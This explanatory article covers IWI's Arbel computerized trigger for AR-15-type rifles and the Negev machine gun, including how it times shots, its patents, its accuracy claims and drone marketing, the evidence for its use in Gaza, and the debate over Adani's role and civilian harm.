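# IWI Arbel: a computerized trigger for rifles and machine guns, and its use in the Gaza war

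## What Arbel is and how it came to market

Arbel is a computerized trigger system for rifles and light machine guns, made by Israel Weapon Industries (IWI). It adds a setting, Arbel mode, to the selector, the lever that switches a weapon between safe and its firing modes. In Arbel mode, the soldier aims and pulls the trigger, and the first round fires mechanically, as it would from an ordinary weapon. A small computer then influences when later rounds fire, until the soldier releases the trigger. On a rifle, it delays each follow-up shot until motion sensors indicate that the weapon is steady, and on a machine gun it slows the rate of fire. IWI showed the system in India in 2022, launched it in 2024 and now sells it mainly as a defence against small drones. Soldiers of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used it in Gaza from October 2023.

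The journalist Felice Friedson tried the rifle at IWI's range for the Ynetnews article *‘One bullet will not be enough’*. The first round felt familiar to her, but for later ones she had to stay steady and wait for the system to time the next shot. An instructor there told shooters to hold the trigger all the way back and "let the gun shoot by itself."

That instruction goes against normal practice with a rifle. In semi-automatic fire, each pull of the trigger fires one round, and the soldier has to release the trigger before firing again. The soldier controls each pull, but working the trigger takes attention and can disturb the aim. In automatic fire, the weapon keeps shooting for as long as the soldier holds the trigger, at a rate its mechanism sets, and the recoil of one round pushes the barrel off line before the next one leaves. In Arbel mode on a rifle, the soldier holds the trigger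 as in automatic fire, but the rifle fires single shots, each timed separately.

Fire control equipment helps a weapon hit its target by working out where to aim or when to fire. Arbel only works out when to fire, so the term fits as long as it is not taken to mean that the computer aims. Arbel has no camera or rangefinder, and IWI's director for Europe, who gives only the name Semion for security reasons, said in all4shooters' *IWI Arbel computerised weapon system* that it does not track, "see" or "know" the target. IWI has not settled on a label. According to Breaking Defense's *Israel’s IWI unveils new ‘computerized’ Arbel firing system for rifles, LMGs* (2024), the company did not describe Arbel at the launch as exactly a fire control system. The article contrasted it with Israeli company Smartshooter's product, which releases a bullet only when locked on the target. But IWI (2024) wrote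 of a "built-in fire control system" in its press release that same week, and its trade-fair entry, Enforce Tac's *ARBEL*, uses the term "Intelligent Fire Control System".

IWI presents Arbel as a way to help soldiers who are tired, heavily loaded and under stress hit enemies who show themselves only briefly, for about three seconds by the company's estimate. Kotlarski's report for the defence publisher Janes, *IWI unveils Arbel accuracy-improvement electronic firing system*, lists the physical causes of missed shots that the system is supposed to offset: a raised heart rate, hard breathing, flinching, spasms and muscle fatigue. Machine guns fire so fast that their rounds scatter widely, so trained gunners shoot in short bursts, typically of 3 to 10 rounds, Semion told all4shooters. With a slower rate of fire, he said, the gunner can hold the trigger and no longer has to time the bursts.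 IWI claims that Arbel makes soldiers up to three times as accurate.

IWI, the company behind these claims, is one of the better-known makers of military small arms. It began in 1933 as part of the state-owned Israel Military Industries, produced the Uzi submachine gun, and became a private company under its present name in 2005. Its main plant is in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. IWI belongs to SK Group, a private defence group founded and owned by Samy Katsav. According to Globes' *Thailand procures Israeli drone interception system* (2026), the group has 2,000 employees and supplies products to more than 60 countries. Its other companies include Meprolight, which makes weapon sights, Camero-Tech, which makes devices for seeing through walls, Israel Shipyards and the Greek firm ELVO. Semion told Ynetnews that Meprolight is a natural partner for Arbel because a buyer can get the weapon,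 sight and trigger system from one supplier.

### The rifle version and the Negev version

AR-15-type rifles, which include the American M16 and M4, have two halves joined by two pins. The upper receiver carries the barrel and the bolt, and the lower receiver holds the trigger mechanism. IWI builds the rifle version of Arbel into a replacement lower receiver, so an army can keep the upper half, the sights and the standard 5.56 mm ammunition. Semion described the swap as simple. IWI's own rifle of this type is the Arad, but the company says the Arbel receiver also fits other makers' 5.56 mm AR-15-type rifles.

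The Negev is IWI's light machine gun, a portable automatic weapon for sustained fire. On the Negev, the whole system sits in the pistol grip, and the gunner converts the weapon by swapping the grip. The rifle version times each round, but on the Negev "it's about managing the cadence of fire", Semion told Ynetnews. Kotlarski reported that IWI had changed some of the algorithms between the two versions but kept the core principles.

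Both versions consist of an electromechanical trigger, sensors, a processor and a removable battery. Arbel works with any sight because its sensors track the weapon's movement, not the target. Prus, in *Mature and affordable*, listed iron sights, red-dot sights, low-power telescopic sights, night vision and thermal imaging. The soldier still has to see the target through the sight.

Published weights for Arbel differ because the machine-gun version is heavier than the rifle version. For the rifle, Breaking Defense gave less than one pound (about 450 g) in April 2024, and later interviews with Semion put the added weight at about 400 g or slightly less, most of it battery. For the Negev, the 2024 figure was under two pounds (about 900 g), and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, describing the 2025 version, gave 900 g for the new grip. *Thailand receives IWI's ARBEL anti-drone solution*, published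 in The Jerusalem Post in October 2026, gives the larger figure for Arbel in general, although Thailand had its existing rifles converted and 900 g is the weight of the machine-gun grip.

At the 2024 launch, IWI promised that the battery would last up to 60 hours of continuous operation. The figure for the 2025 version is 50 hours, but sources differ on the conditions. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter gives 50 hours "with the safety on", while all4shooters gives 50 hours with the selector in Arbel mode. The difference matters to a soldier planning a patrol, because a weapon in Arbel mode is ready to fire and one on safe is not. It is also unclear whether the drop from 60 hours reflects a different battery or a stricter way of counting. If the battery runs out, the rifle still works as a standard semi-automatic, according to Prus.

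### From design work to launch

Kotlarski wrote in April 2024 that IWI had developed Arbel over the previous nine years, and company officials told Breaking Defense it had taken almost a decade, which puts the start at around 2014 or 2015. IWI first tested the system on its Tavor and Carmel rifles. By the time of production, it had moved to the AR-15 pattern, which Semion called the most widely used. He added that the company could adapt the system to other rifles relatively quickly.

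Arbel's earliest documented public showing was in India, at DefExpo 2022. This state-backed arms fair ran from 18 to 22 October in Gandhinagar, Gujarat, according to Kajal's *Defexpo 2022* (2022), written for Janes. Adani Defence and Aerospace, the arms business of the Indian conglomerate Adani, presented Arbel there with IWI. Asian Lite's *India’s first AI-based futuristic firing System unveiled* (2022) described the system on 25 October, and *ARBEL AI-based Firing System* (2022), by Katoch, a retired Indian general, followed on 31 October. The two articles share whole sentences, so they probably draw on the same publicity material and count as one source for what the system could do, though they are good evidence for the event itself. Both list the Tavor, the ACE (another IWI rifle) and the Negev among the weapons that Arbel would fit, a different selection from the one IWI later put into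 production. Both also describe a battery, a control unit, motion and trigger sensors and a microprocessor, which closely matches the later product.

No advertisement, trade-fair showing or press report of Arbel from before October 2022 has come to light, although some accounts date its marketing to 2021. That date may come from a related patent granted that year. In September 2021 a separate company, Elbit Systems UK, unveiled a different Israeli rifle computer, ARCAS, at a London arms fair, as Kotlarski and Cranny-Evans (2021) reported in *DSEI 2021*. ARCAS is designed to give the soldier information from the force's battle-management system.

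IWI planned to launch Arbel in late 2023. Semion told Ynetnews that the company postponed the launch "because of the events in Israel". IWI launched Arbel on 4 April 2024, about half a year after its first reported use in Gaza. The press release called Arbel the world's first computerized small arms system. It left out the term "AI" and Adani's name, both of which had appeared in the Indian publicity. Middle East Eye's *Israel using AI weapons system co-produced with Indian firm* commented on Adani's omission in November 2024.

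About a week before the announcement, IWI had invited journalists to a range in northern Israel. An operator fired at targets on a course and brought down a drone at around 80 metres, Breaking Defense reported. Company officials named no buyer, but they hoped to sell to the IDF, to American and other special operations forces, and to Western militaries more broadly. They described mass production as the next stage.

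### The turn to drones and the first sales

Arbel was promoted for use against drones from its launch, but this was not at first its main selling point. The April 2024 press release was mostly about the Negev and ground targets, and mentioned "drone take-downs" as a further use. In 2025 IWI released a revised version that gave the two weapons different roles. The Negev gained an Arbel-assisted burst mode alongside its ordinary automatic fire, chiefly to save ammunition, and the company now promoted the rifle for shooting down drones, at distances of up to about 450 metres by its own account. According to *Defense & Security 2025*, a report from an arms fair in Bangkok (Grevatt, 2025), SK Group was marketing Arbel primarily as a counter-drone system by November 2025. In its October 2026 announcements, the group calls the rifle version the Arbel Anti-Drone System.

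Small drones that scout, drop explosives or fly into their targets have become a danger to individual soldiers, which is the commercial case for Arbel. Most counter-drone equipment is a separate device that somebody has to buy and carry, while Arbel converts a rifle the soldier already has. Semion declined to give Ynetnews a price but said it was in the range of a standard assault rifle. That is a considerable expense per soldier for an army that already owns its rifles, though small compared with the cost of a dedicated air-defence system.

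Thailand is the first buyer the company has named. Doron Korol, SK Group's head of Asia-Pacific sales, had told Grevatt at the Bangkok fair that the country might acquire Arbel in 2026, and Janes understood that the proposal was for Thai special forces. On 22 October 2026 Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported the purchase, citing unnamed sources, and IWI announced it the same day. *Thailand deploys Israeli-developed anti-drone system* (Swan, 2026) relayed the company's statement that the system was operational and that local personnel had completed their training. *Israeli defense company says this trigger is programmed to shoot drones* (Terrill, 2026) also attributed the news to IWI. As reported by Swan and The Jerusalem Post, the announcement does not include the number of rifles or the price, so the purchase could range from a trial batch to general issue.

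IWI sells Arbel either in its own new weapons or as a conversion of the customer's rifles, and Thailand chose the conversion. According to Globes, IWI teams replaced the rifles' lower receivers. The rifles were therefore presumably AR-15 types, not the Tavors and Galils that Globes had reported at the front during Thailand's recent fighting with Cambodia. IWI says that Thai officials are discussing a further order and that other countries in the region are at various stages of procurement.

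The number of other armies that have Arbel is much less certain. Globes reported "implementation, or ongoing integration, in some 25 other countries", but did not list them or separate the armies that use the system from those still fitting it. In the earlier interview with Ynetnews, Semion counted "about 10 to 15 countries in different stages of implementation" and expected 40 to 50 per cent of European countries to be engaged with the system in 2026. The higher count in Globes may reflect a year of good sales or a looser definition of integration. Korol said in November 2025 that Western armed forces were already operating Arbel, but would not elaborate. The European forces that Prus mentioned were only evaluating it. Several articles on the Thai purchase give a figure of more than 60 countries, but it covers customers for all the group's products, not Arbel specifically.

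Arbel's public history began in India, but India had not adopted the system when IWI's chief executive, Shuki Schwartz, spoke to NDTV for *Israel Is Turning Rifles Into Drone Interceptors*. He spoke some time after the Indian-Pakistani fighting of May 2025, and said that talks with Indian customers were under way and that a deal would bring production to India. Semion told Ynetnews that, for now, IWI makes "everything in Israel".

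## How Arbel times shots and how much that helps

Arbel controls only the timing of follow-up shots, so any gain in accuracy has to come from firing at better moments. IWI's interviews and patents give the same order of events in a single trigger pull, but they differ on the release rule, the condition that the weapon's movement must meet before the computer allows the next shot.

### One pull of the trigger

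Recoil from the unassisted first round pushes the rifle off target. If the soldier keeps holding the trigger, motion sensors track the rifle as the soldier steadies it. Semion told all4shooters that the system separates involuntary movement, such as barrel wobble, recoil and muscle tremor, from deliberate movement, such as following a target or switching to another one. It needs to do this because a soldier following a drone can keep the rifle well controlled while moving it.

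The computer keeps comparing the movement with the release rule and fires the next round only when the movement fits. Each round brings new recoil, so the cycle repeats until the soldier lets go of the trigger. The system then resets, and the next pull fires another unassisted first round.

A soldier who fires one round per pull therefore gets no benefit from Arbel. With the trigger held, the steadier the soldier, the sooner the next round fires. Rounds keep firing only if the soldier steadies the rifle now and then, though Semion told The Jerusalem Post in an earlier interview that "the bullets will keep coming out" while the soldier's finger stays on the trigger. In its interviews, IWI does not explain what happens if the soldier never steadies the rifle.

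### Two release rules

IWI filed its older patent in Israel in 2014, early in Arbel's development, and received the American grant in January 2017. *Apparatus and method for improving hit probability of a firearm* (Shneorson, Sagy and colleagues, 2017) describes a frightened soldier who takes a long time to bring the weapon back on line after the first round, or who keeps pressing the trigger and wastes ammunition. The patented computer records the weapon's direction at the first shot and releases later rounds only when the weapon returns to that direction, within a small margin. In one variant, it works out the reference direction from the moments just before the trigger pull.

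This rule makes sense if the first shot was well aimed and the target stays where it is. The computer cannot detect the target, so it uses where the soldier was pointing the gun when they chose to fire. If the first shot was badly aimed, the rule directs the later rounds towards the same wrong point. It hardly works against a drone, which has usually moved by the second round.

The patent granted in January 2021, *Firearm controlled by user behavior*, covers a more permissive rule. While the soldier holds the trigger, the computer checks the barrel's movement for "preconfigured motion patterns". The rifle still fires when it returns to its first direction, but it also fires when the soldier steadies it in a new direction or swings it smoothly, as if tracking a target. Jerky movement blocks the next round. The patent lists six situations, which combine a soldier who is standing still or moving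 with a target that is still, moving, or replaced by another.

Suppose a soldier fires at one target and then, still holding the trigger back, swings the rifle to a second. Under the 2017 rule, the rifle doesn't fire again until it points back at the first target, while under the 2021 rule it fires as soon as the soldier has settled on the second. The 2021 patent also describes an optional maximum angle away from the first shot and an optional time limit after which automatic release ends. Using both would make the 2021 rule much stricter.

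Patent Leaderboard's *Naor Sagy*, a list of one inventor's patents, shows IWI as the assignee of both documents and Sagy and Shneorson as the inventors. However, a patent does not prove what a product contains. Both documents cover optional image sensors, for example, but Arbel has no camera.

IWI's public explanations do not make clear which rule the company uses. Kotlarski (2024) wrote in Janes that Arbel reads how the shooter presents the weapon shortly before the first shot, then releases follow-up shots when the weapon points in "the optimal direction". That sounds like the 2017 patent. Semion later told all4shooters that Arbel does not rely on the accuracy of the first shot or assess it. This would fit either patent, since a computer can store the direction of a shot without knowing whether it hit. But he added that after a miss the shooter can realign the rifle and still get timed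 follow-up shots, and that the system works while the shooter tracks a target. Both features match the 2021 rule. IWI may have changed the software as it shifted its focus to drones, it may combine both rules, or Kotlarski may have condensed a longer explanation. A rifle sold for shooting at drones presumably uses something close to the 2021 rule, because the older rule would delay shots until the rifle pointed where the drone used to be.

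Under either rule, the computer uses control of the weapon as a proxy for good aim, so if a soldier holds the rifle steady on the wrong spot, Arbel still fires. Semion's answers in the all4shooters interview contradict its introduction, which describes the algorithm as "knowing" when the operator is on target.

### Slower fire on the Negev

The machine-gun version works more simply, by lengthening the gap between rounds. This gives the gunner more time to bring the barrel back on target, which reduces dispersion, the spread of shots around the average point of aim. Semion told all4shooters that the gunner can shift aim during a burst, as in ordinary automatic fire, and that the system adjusts the rate of fire to the situation and the gunner's input, but did not explain how it does so.

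He also claimed "a superior hits-per-second ratio". Slower fire achieves that only if each round's chance of hitting rises by a larger factor than the rate of fire drops. Slower fire also has a tactical drawback, because gunners often fire to keep an enemy under cover without expecting to hit anyone, and a wide spread of rounds can serve that purpose well enough.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and describe no real weapon. Let the target be a disc with a radius r of 0.25 m, and let the shots scatter around the point of aim in a circular normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. The standard deviation σ, the same horizontally and vertically, measures the dispersion. If the soldier aims exactly at the centre, the hit probability of one round is

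P = 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²)

With σ at 0.5 m, r²/2σ² is 0.125 and the hit probability P is about 12%. If better timing cuts σ to 0.3 m, r²/2σ² rises to 0.347 and P to about 29%. Cutting the dispersion by 40% multiplies the hit probability by about 2.5, so the claimed increase of "two to three times" does not require a dramatic improvement in steadiness.

| Invented case | σ = 0.5 m | σ = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
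| Hit probability, aim on the centre | 12% | 29% |
| Rounds per second | 4 | 2 |
| Hits per second | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Average rounds per hit | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Hit probability, aim 0.75 m off | 4% | 2% |

Waiting for better moments slows the rate of fire, though. If shots come half as fast, hits per second rise by a factor of only about 1.25, and if the rate fell below 40% of the original, the soldier would score fewer hits per second than before. The saving in ammunition is much larger than the gain in speed. The unassisted first round also reduces the benefit. In a five-round string where only the last four rounds improve, the expected number of hits rises from about 0.6 to 1.3, a factor of 2.2.

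When the soldier aims at the wrong place, tighter dispersion can lower the hit probability because fewer stray rounds land on the target by luck. In the last row of the table, where the aim is 0.75 m off, it halves the hit probability. In this example, tighter dispersion goes from helping to hurting at an aiming error between 0.5 and 0.6 m.

Errors of that size are easy to make against drones. A rifle bullet needs more than half a second to cover 450 m, and a drone crossing at 10 m/s moves more than 5 m in that time. The soldier has to aim that far ahead of the drone and allow for the bullet's drop. Arbel calculates neither correction, and Kotlarski noted that keeping the right lead remains the shooter's task. Arbel can only reduce errors from unsteadiness and from working the trigger, although an IWI product executive told NDTV that it takes "human error out of the equation".

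### The accuracy claims

IWI has used its main figure, an improvement of up to three times, for several different quantities. Kotlarski reported a promise to make follow-up shots two to three times as accurate. In its launch release, IWI claimed an increase of "up to three times" in lethality, accuracy and survivability, although firing-range tests cannot measure a soldier's survival. The release for the revised version, published in Mönch's *IWI introduces next-generation computerized weapon system*, repeats the figure with the words "compared to unassisted firing". By October 2026, The Jerusalem Post was relaying the claim as a two- to threefold rise in hit probability against static and moving threats. None of these claims comes with a distance, target size, number of shooters or number of rounds.

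The possible gain also depends on the soldier's hit rate without Arbel, since a soldier who already hits with more than a third of rounds cannot triple that rate. The launch release gave an 80–90% hit rate for the Negev with Arbel against moving targets. If the threefold gain refers to the same test, the gunner hit with roughly 27–30% of rounds without Arbel, which would suggest a fairly large or close target. Zona Militar, whose reporter watched a Negev demonstration, printed the same 80–90% and "2 to 3 times" figures but no shot count, so it adds little to the company's claims.

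At the March 2024 demonstration, IWI showed Breaking Defense that both weapons put more rounds into a marked box with Arbel than without it, at various ranges. NDTV watched a range test in which Arbel mode produced more than twice as many hits as "continuous fire", and in less time. The result is plausible, but if "continuous fire" means automatic fire, it is easy to beat with a rifle. Shneorson and colleagues wrote in the 2017 patent that soldiers in combat commonly set their weapons to single shots and only rarely to automatic. A comparison with the same soldiers firing carefully in semi-automatic would be more useful to an army. It would also help to separate the effect of the computer's timing from that of not having to pull the trigger again, since IWI counts both as benefits.

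The drone demonstrations took place at much shorter distances than IWI advertises. The drone that an operator brought down in front of journalists in 2024 was about 80 m away, and Breaking Defense gave neither its speed nor the number of rounds fired. At IWI's own shooting range, a speaker told Ynetnews that four of five shots had hit a drone at 100 m. One struck the battery compartment, another disabled the camera, and others hit the parts that hold the propellers. The Ynetnews article doesn't give the drone's speed. With only five shots, the 95% confidence interval for the hit probability runs from about 28% to 99%. The first round of any string is unassisted, so Arbel may have timed only three of the four hits. Semion said that the company uses the smallest and simplest drones for its demonstrations.

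The only evidence for longer distances comes from the company. Semion told Ynetnews that IWI had shot down drones at 450 m in daylight with ordinary day scopes and at about 250 m at night with thermal sights. He gave no fixed limit, saying "there is no real measurement" because the range depends on whether the shooter can see the drone and aim at it. The longest successful shot is also no basis for estimating how often others would hit at that distance. According to the release in Mönch, shooters can rest the rifle on a bipod or any other support, which makes a long shot considerably easier, but the release does not specify whether they did so at 450 m. Prus attributed both ranges to "live fire tests and operational use".

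Semion's figures for ammunition are more modest. He said that IWI could bring down a drone with as few as four to five rounds, in two to three seconds. He also put the cost of an interception at $10 to $20, with cartridges at about a dollar each, which implies 10 to 20 rounds. Four or five is therefore probably better than typical.

Ynet News' *IWI turns rifles into anti-drone killers*, based on a visit by the broadcaster ILTV, gives the largest improvement, with hit probability rising from around 5% to over 70%, apparently for a moving drone at 250 m. This fourteenfold increase is far beyond the company's usual claim. In the formula above, dispersion would have to shrink to about a fifth of its original size. The figure is not usable without the test conditions, and the 70% could be the chance of at least one hit from several rounds rather than the hit probability of one round.

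No independent trial of Arbel is public, at least in English. Kotlarski wrote that several foreign armed forces had assessed the system, but none of them has published results. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Completes Extensive Testing of Advanced Counter-Drone Technologies* (2025) names Smartshooter, the maker of a competing rifle system, as a participant in the official Israeli drone-defence trials, but does not name IWI. In November 2026, Israeli and American forces tested about 20 more systems in a campaign called Black Sands. Israel National News' *Israel and US put 20 anti-drone systems to the test* (2026) gives no results and does not name the products, so it is unclear whether Arbel was included.

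There are no public figures from combat either. IWI calls Arbel combat-proven, but when Ynetnews asked for operational numbers, Semion replied that the company keeps "a healthy distance" from them and hears only in general terms that the system works. It is therefore hard to know what "operational use" means in the 450 m claim. It is reasonable to believe that Arbel improves follow-up shots under some conditions, since the mechanism is sound and reporters have seen it work, but how much it helps soldiers is unknown.

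### Whether Arbel is AI

IWI kept its launch label, "computerized", for the revised version, and many defence reporters have used the word too. Terrill wrote of a "computerized rifle trigger" in November 2026. Other publicity uses vaguer terms, such as "complex algorithm" in NDTV's article and "intelligent processing" in the Enforce Tac trade-fair entry.

The label "AI" dates from the Indian publicity of 2022 and has since returned. Autonomy Global's *Israel Weapon Industries Unveils ARBEL* has "AI-Driven Aiming System" in its headline, but its text describes only sensors and shot timing and ends with a public relations firm's contact details. "Aiming" is also wrong, because the soldier does all of it. Benson and Novoselsky (2026) also wrote, in *Israeli AI Turns Standard Rifles into Drone Killers*, that IWI embeds artificial intelligence in the rifle. That claim came at least partly from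 IWI, whose chief product manager told them, "The AI allows the user to focus on the target."

Whether the manager was right depends on what "AI" means. Some people use it for any software that reads sensors and acts on the readings, which would include Arbel and many other devices. In current usage, AI mostly means a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that engineers write. No published description of Arbel shows such a model. The rule in the 2017 patent compares two directions, which requires only geometry. The claims of *Firearm controlled by user behavior* require the computer to match movements against patterns fixed in advance. The claims would allow engineers to derive those patterns from recordings of many shooters, or to train a small model to recognise them. IWI has not said that it did either, so the evidence supports describing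 Arbel as "computerized".

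## What is known of its use in Gaza

The best evidence that Israeli soldiers used Arbel in Gaza is a single sentence in Janes. On 4 April 2024, the day IWI launched the system, Kotlarski wrote that IDF personnel had first deployed it there in October 2023. Janes is a specialist defence publisher and Kotlarski had photographed an Arbel-equipped Negev himself, so the report deserves some trust. But he introduced the claim with "Janes has learnt" and named no source. If the source was IWI, it stood to gain from buyers believing its product had seen combat. "Deployed" could also mean either that soldiers fired the weapons in battle or only that they carried them.

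Israel's main ground invasion of Gaza began on 27 October 2023. The first users had Arbel with them in its opening days, unless they took part in the smaller raids before it. IWI must have had working systems by then, which fits its original plan to launch the product in late 2023.

### Signs of small-scale use

IWI's statements suggest that few soldiers had Arbel at that stage. In April 2024, company officials told Breaking Defense that mass production had not yet begun and that the IDF was among the customers they hoped to win. They probably wouldn't have said this if the IDF had already bought Arbel in large numbers.

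Semion later gave Ynetnews a possible explanation of how soldiers could have had a product that was not yet in mass production. He said IWI places systems with users early "to get real feedback" from real situations, and counts this as part of research and development. He did not mention the IDF or Gaza when he said this. Still, some Israeli soldiers most likely tried out pre-production systems in October 2023. There is almost no information on how far use spread after April 2024.

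No public source names a unit that had Arbel, gives a number of weapons or describes an engagement. It is unclear whether the soldiers had rifles, machine guns or both. Any rifles may have been Tavors or Carmels from the development phase, not the type IWI now sells. It is also not known whom or what the soldiers fired at. IWI's later focus on drones is weak evidence of what soldiers did with the system in 2023.

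No IDF statement about Arbel or Israeli order for it has become public since. The closest official purchase is of IWI's Arad rifle. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD and IDF Complete Distribution of Thousands of ‘Arad’ Rifles* (2026), the rifles went to rapid response teams, the local squads that protect Israeli communities. The ministry put the deal at about $31 million, including ten years of maintenance. The Arad comes with Arbel only if the customer orders it, and nothing indicates that the ministry did.

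IWI also bid for a large IDF rifle contract that arose from the fighting in Gaza, but lost. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm secures record deal to supply IDF with standardized rifles* named ARI Arms as the winner, with an order for about 10,000 OR-4 rifles and an option for about 10,000 more. The OR-4 is an AR-15-type rifle, so the IDF could perhaps convert it to Arbel later, but there is no sign that it plans to. The IDF's use of a rival product, Smartshooter's SMASH sight, is much better documented.

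IWI has said little about Arbel's use in Gaza. In February 2026, Benson and Novoselsky relayed its claim that Arbel is combat-proven, without naming an army, place or date. In November 2026, Terrill wrote that company officials regard Thailand's deployment as a real-world endorsement. If the Israeli army used Arbel widely, IWI would normally mention that first. But IWI may have diplomatic reasons for not advertising the war in Gaza, so its reticence is only weak evidence that the army's use was limited.

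### The Middle East Eye investigation

On 20 November 2024 Middle East Eye, a London-based news site, reported that Israeli forces were using an "AI weapons system" in Gaza that an Indian company had co-produced. It cited "documents and news reports" it had seen, but did not describe the documents or identify the reports. It said use began in October 2023, as Kotlarski had seven months earlier. The article may have taken that date from Janes, so it is not safe to count it as independent confirmation.

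The investigation added the connection with Adani. It suggested that IWI's launch publicity had left the Indian company out because Adani feared a public backlash, or legal consequences if states imposed sanctions on Israel. Israel's defence ministry referred the site's questions to the military, which did not respond. IWI and Adani did not reply either.

Middle East Eye reported that, according to defence analysts, information on Arbel was so scarce that the extent of its use in Gaza was unclear. Analysts also told the site that Arbel might be less advanced and less widely used than the Israeli systems Lavender and the Gospel. The article said they unanimously believed Arbel had probably helped the army kill Palestinians more efficiently, but none of the analysts it quoted by name described an incident. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence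 think tank, said that Arbel "could easily be used" to make the killing of civilians more efficient. This is a judgement about what the IDF might do with Arbel, which he could make without knowing what soldiers had done with it.

Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, soon repeated the story in an article built around a statement by the advocacy group Jewish Voice for Peace. It kept the analysts' view that Arbel had probably contributed to the killing and Sylvia's point that the effect depends on the army's procedures. It left out the admission that nobody knew how much the IDF had used Arbel, as well as the comparison suggesting that Lavender and the Gospel mattered more.

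Jewish Voice for Peace also argued that Israel's use of Arbel violated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which Israel signed in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence from its scope, so it is a poor basis for the charge.

Amnesty International's *Made in India* (2026), an investigation of Indian arms exports, cites the Middle East Eye article as one of two references for the statement that media reports have shown Israeli forces using Indian weapons in Gaza. It does not mention that the article left open the extent of use and the division of work between IWI and Adani.

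### Why Lavender and the Gospel are different

Middle East Eye and Common Dreams both discussed Arbel alongside Lavender and the Gospel, two target-generation programs, which propose people or places to attack. According to *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025), the IDF reportedly uses the Gospel to build profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender to build profiles of people. Analysts then review the profiles, and the military may strike the targets, mostly from the air.

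Sylvia cites media reports that the IDF tolerated an error rate of about 10% in Lavender and that human checks could last less than a minute. The IDF describes these systems as tools that help analysts manage intelligence and denies that they create targets on their own. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *Israel's Targeting AI*, Sylvia doubted that the Gospel was as capable as reported. He thought it more likely that software found patterns in the intelligence and people then created the targets.

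On either account, the software helps determine whom or what the military attacks. Arbel does not help select targets, because it starts working only after a soldier has picked a target and fired once. An error in Arbel therefore fires a round at a bad moment, rather than putting the wrong person on a list as an error in Lavender can.

Calling all three "AI weapons" can therefore lead readers to apply evidence about one to another. Middle East Eye, for example, quoted a United Nations committee's concern about Israel's use of AI "in directing its military campaign". That concern is about choosing targets and does not depend on Arbel. The reported scale of the bombing is likewise no evidence of how many soldiers carried a computerized trigger.

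### Whether Adani co-produced Arbel

The first evidence for co-production is the joint presentation at DefExpo in 2022, where Ashish Rajvanshi, the head of Adani Defence and Aerospace, spoke about Arbel's benefits for tired and stressed soldiers. Adani was clearly involved with the product, but it may have helped design Arbel, made parts for it, or only hoped to sell it or build it locally in the future.

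Middle East Eye's headline went beyond what its reporters had established. They wrote that each company's role was unclear. They thought both firms had probably helped make the electronics and other components, with final assembly in Israel, but gave no source for this. Girish Linganna, an Indian defence analyst they interviewed, said only that it can be hard to determine where such systems are made.

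The evidence suggests that IWI designed the system alone. The company filed its first patent on the idea eight years before the Indian showing, and Kotlarski credited the development to IWI. Semion's statement to Ynetnews that IWI makes everything in Israel is also evidence against co-production, although he was describing current production and may have meant assembly, not every small part. IWI's chief executive has also said that an Indian order would bring production to India, which suggests that India isn't already making the system.

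Adani and IWI have a manufacturing joint venture called PLR Systems. FORCE, an Indian defence magazine, reported that PLR had delivered a first batch of 2,000 Negev machine guns to the Indian armed forces, out of a contract for 41,000, after IWI transferred the technology. This suggests a plausible role for Adani in 2022. The Jerusalem Post explains that India has tightened its rules on self-reliance and now sets a threshold of at least 50% local production, and that Israeli arms companies have adapted. An Israeli company that wants Indian orders therefore has good reason to present a new product with an Indian partner long before any production moves there. Adani was probably IWI's partner for marketing and possible future production in India, but the public evidence does not establish that it co-produced the Arbel.

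In a July 2026 investigation, Amnesty International examined trade records for 2,596 shipments from India to Israel between 7 October 2023 and 30 November 2025. It named PLR Systems and the Negev, but did not list Arbel among the exports it identified. PLR sent IWI 10,571 feeding trays, the metal plates that guide belted ammunition into a machine gun, in 30 shipments during 2024 and 2025. Amnesty concluded that the trays were for Negevs because the Negev is the only machine gun IWI makes. PLR also exported 33,033 bolt carriers and related assemblies to IWI.

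These findings strengthen the case that Adani's joint venture supplies parts for IWI weapons. They do not show that it supplies parts for Arbel, which sits in the pistol grip on the Negev. An Indian feeding tray could be in a Negev with or without Arbel. The trays in Amnesty's data also left India too late to be in any weapon soldiers carried in October 2023.

The data cannot rule out Indian parts in Arbel either. Amnesty searched the customs codes for arms, ammunition and armoured vehicles, so it would have missed circuit boards or motion sensors shipped as ordinary electronics. It also discarded hundreds of shipments of parts such as triggers and sights, because they fit both civilian and military guns. It could not determine how many of the Indian parts reached the Israeli military and how many left Israel in exported weapons. Amnesty wrote to the companies, their parent firms and their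 joint-venture partners, but had received no written reply when it published.

### Whether better accuracy protects civilians

The humanitarian argument for a system like Arbel is that soldiers who hit more often need fewer rounds, so fewer stray bullets can hit somebody else. This matters a great deal in a crowded city. In the invented example from the previous section, tighter dispersion cut the average number of rounds per hit from 8.5 to 3.4. A soldier who stopped firing after the first hit would miss 2.4 times on average instead of 7.5. Middle East Eye mentioned this argument but did not quote anybody who makes it. IWI's own publicity does not lead with the protection of bystanders.

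Sylvia rejects the argument in the case of Gaza, as does Antony Loewenstein, a journalist who wrote a book on Israel's export of military technology. Loewenstein told Middle East Eye that "targeting civilians was the point" of the Israeli campaign. If he is right, a more accurate rifle makes things worse, because a soldier who aims at a civilian is more likely to hit them. Sylvia argued more generally that Arbel's effect depends "solely" on the military's procedures and its commitment to the laws of war. In his view, armies that dehumanise a population often use more efficient tools to cause more destruction.

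Sylvia applied the same reasoning to target-generation systems in 2025. He argued that accurate systems can reduce deaths from mistaken identity if an army demands strong evidence before it treats somebody as a target, but can serve an effectively indiscriminate campaign if the army accepts weak evidence. He had given an example from the air war in an earlier commentary for RUSI, writing that Israel has large stocks of precision weapons and detailed knowledge of the places it bombs, so most civilian deaths from its air strikes result from decisions the military made knowingly.

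The comparison with air strikes is only partly apt, because planners of an air strike may have hours of surveillance to draw on, while a soldier under fire may have seconds and can miss badly without meaning to harm bystanders. "Solely" is thus too strong for small arms, since stray rounds kill some civilians even when an army follows good rules. But Sylvia is right that accuracy cannot help a person at whom a soldier deliberately aims, whether out of malice, under orders, or after mistaking a civilian for a fighter.

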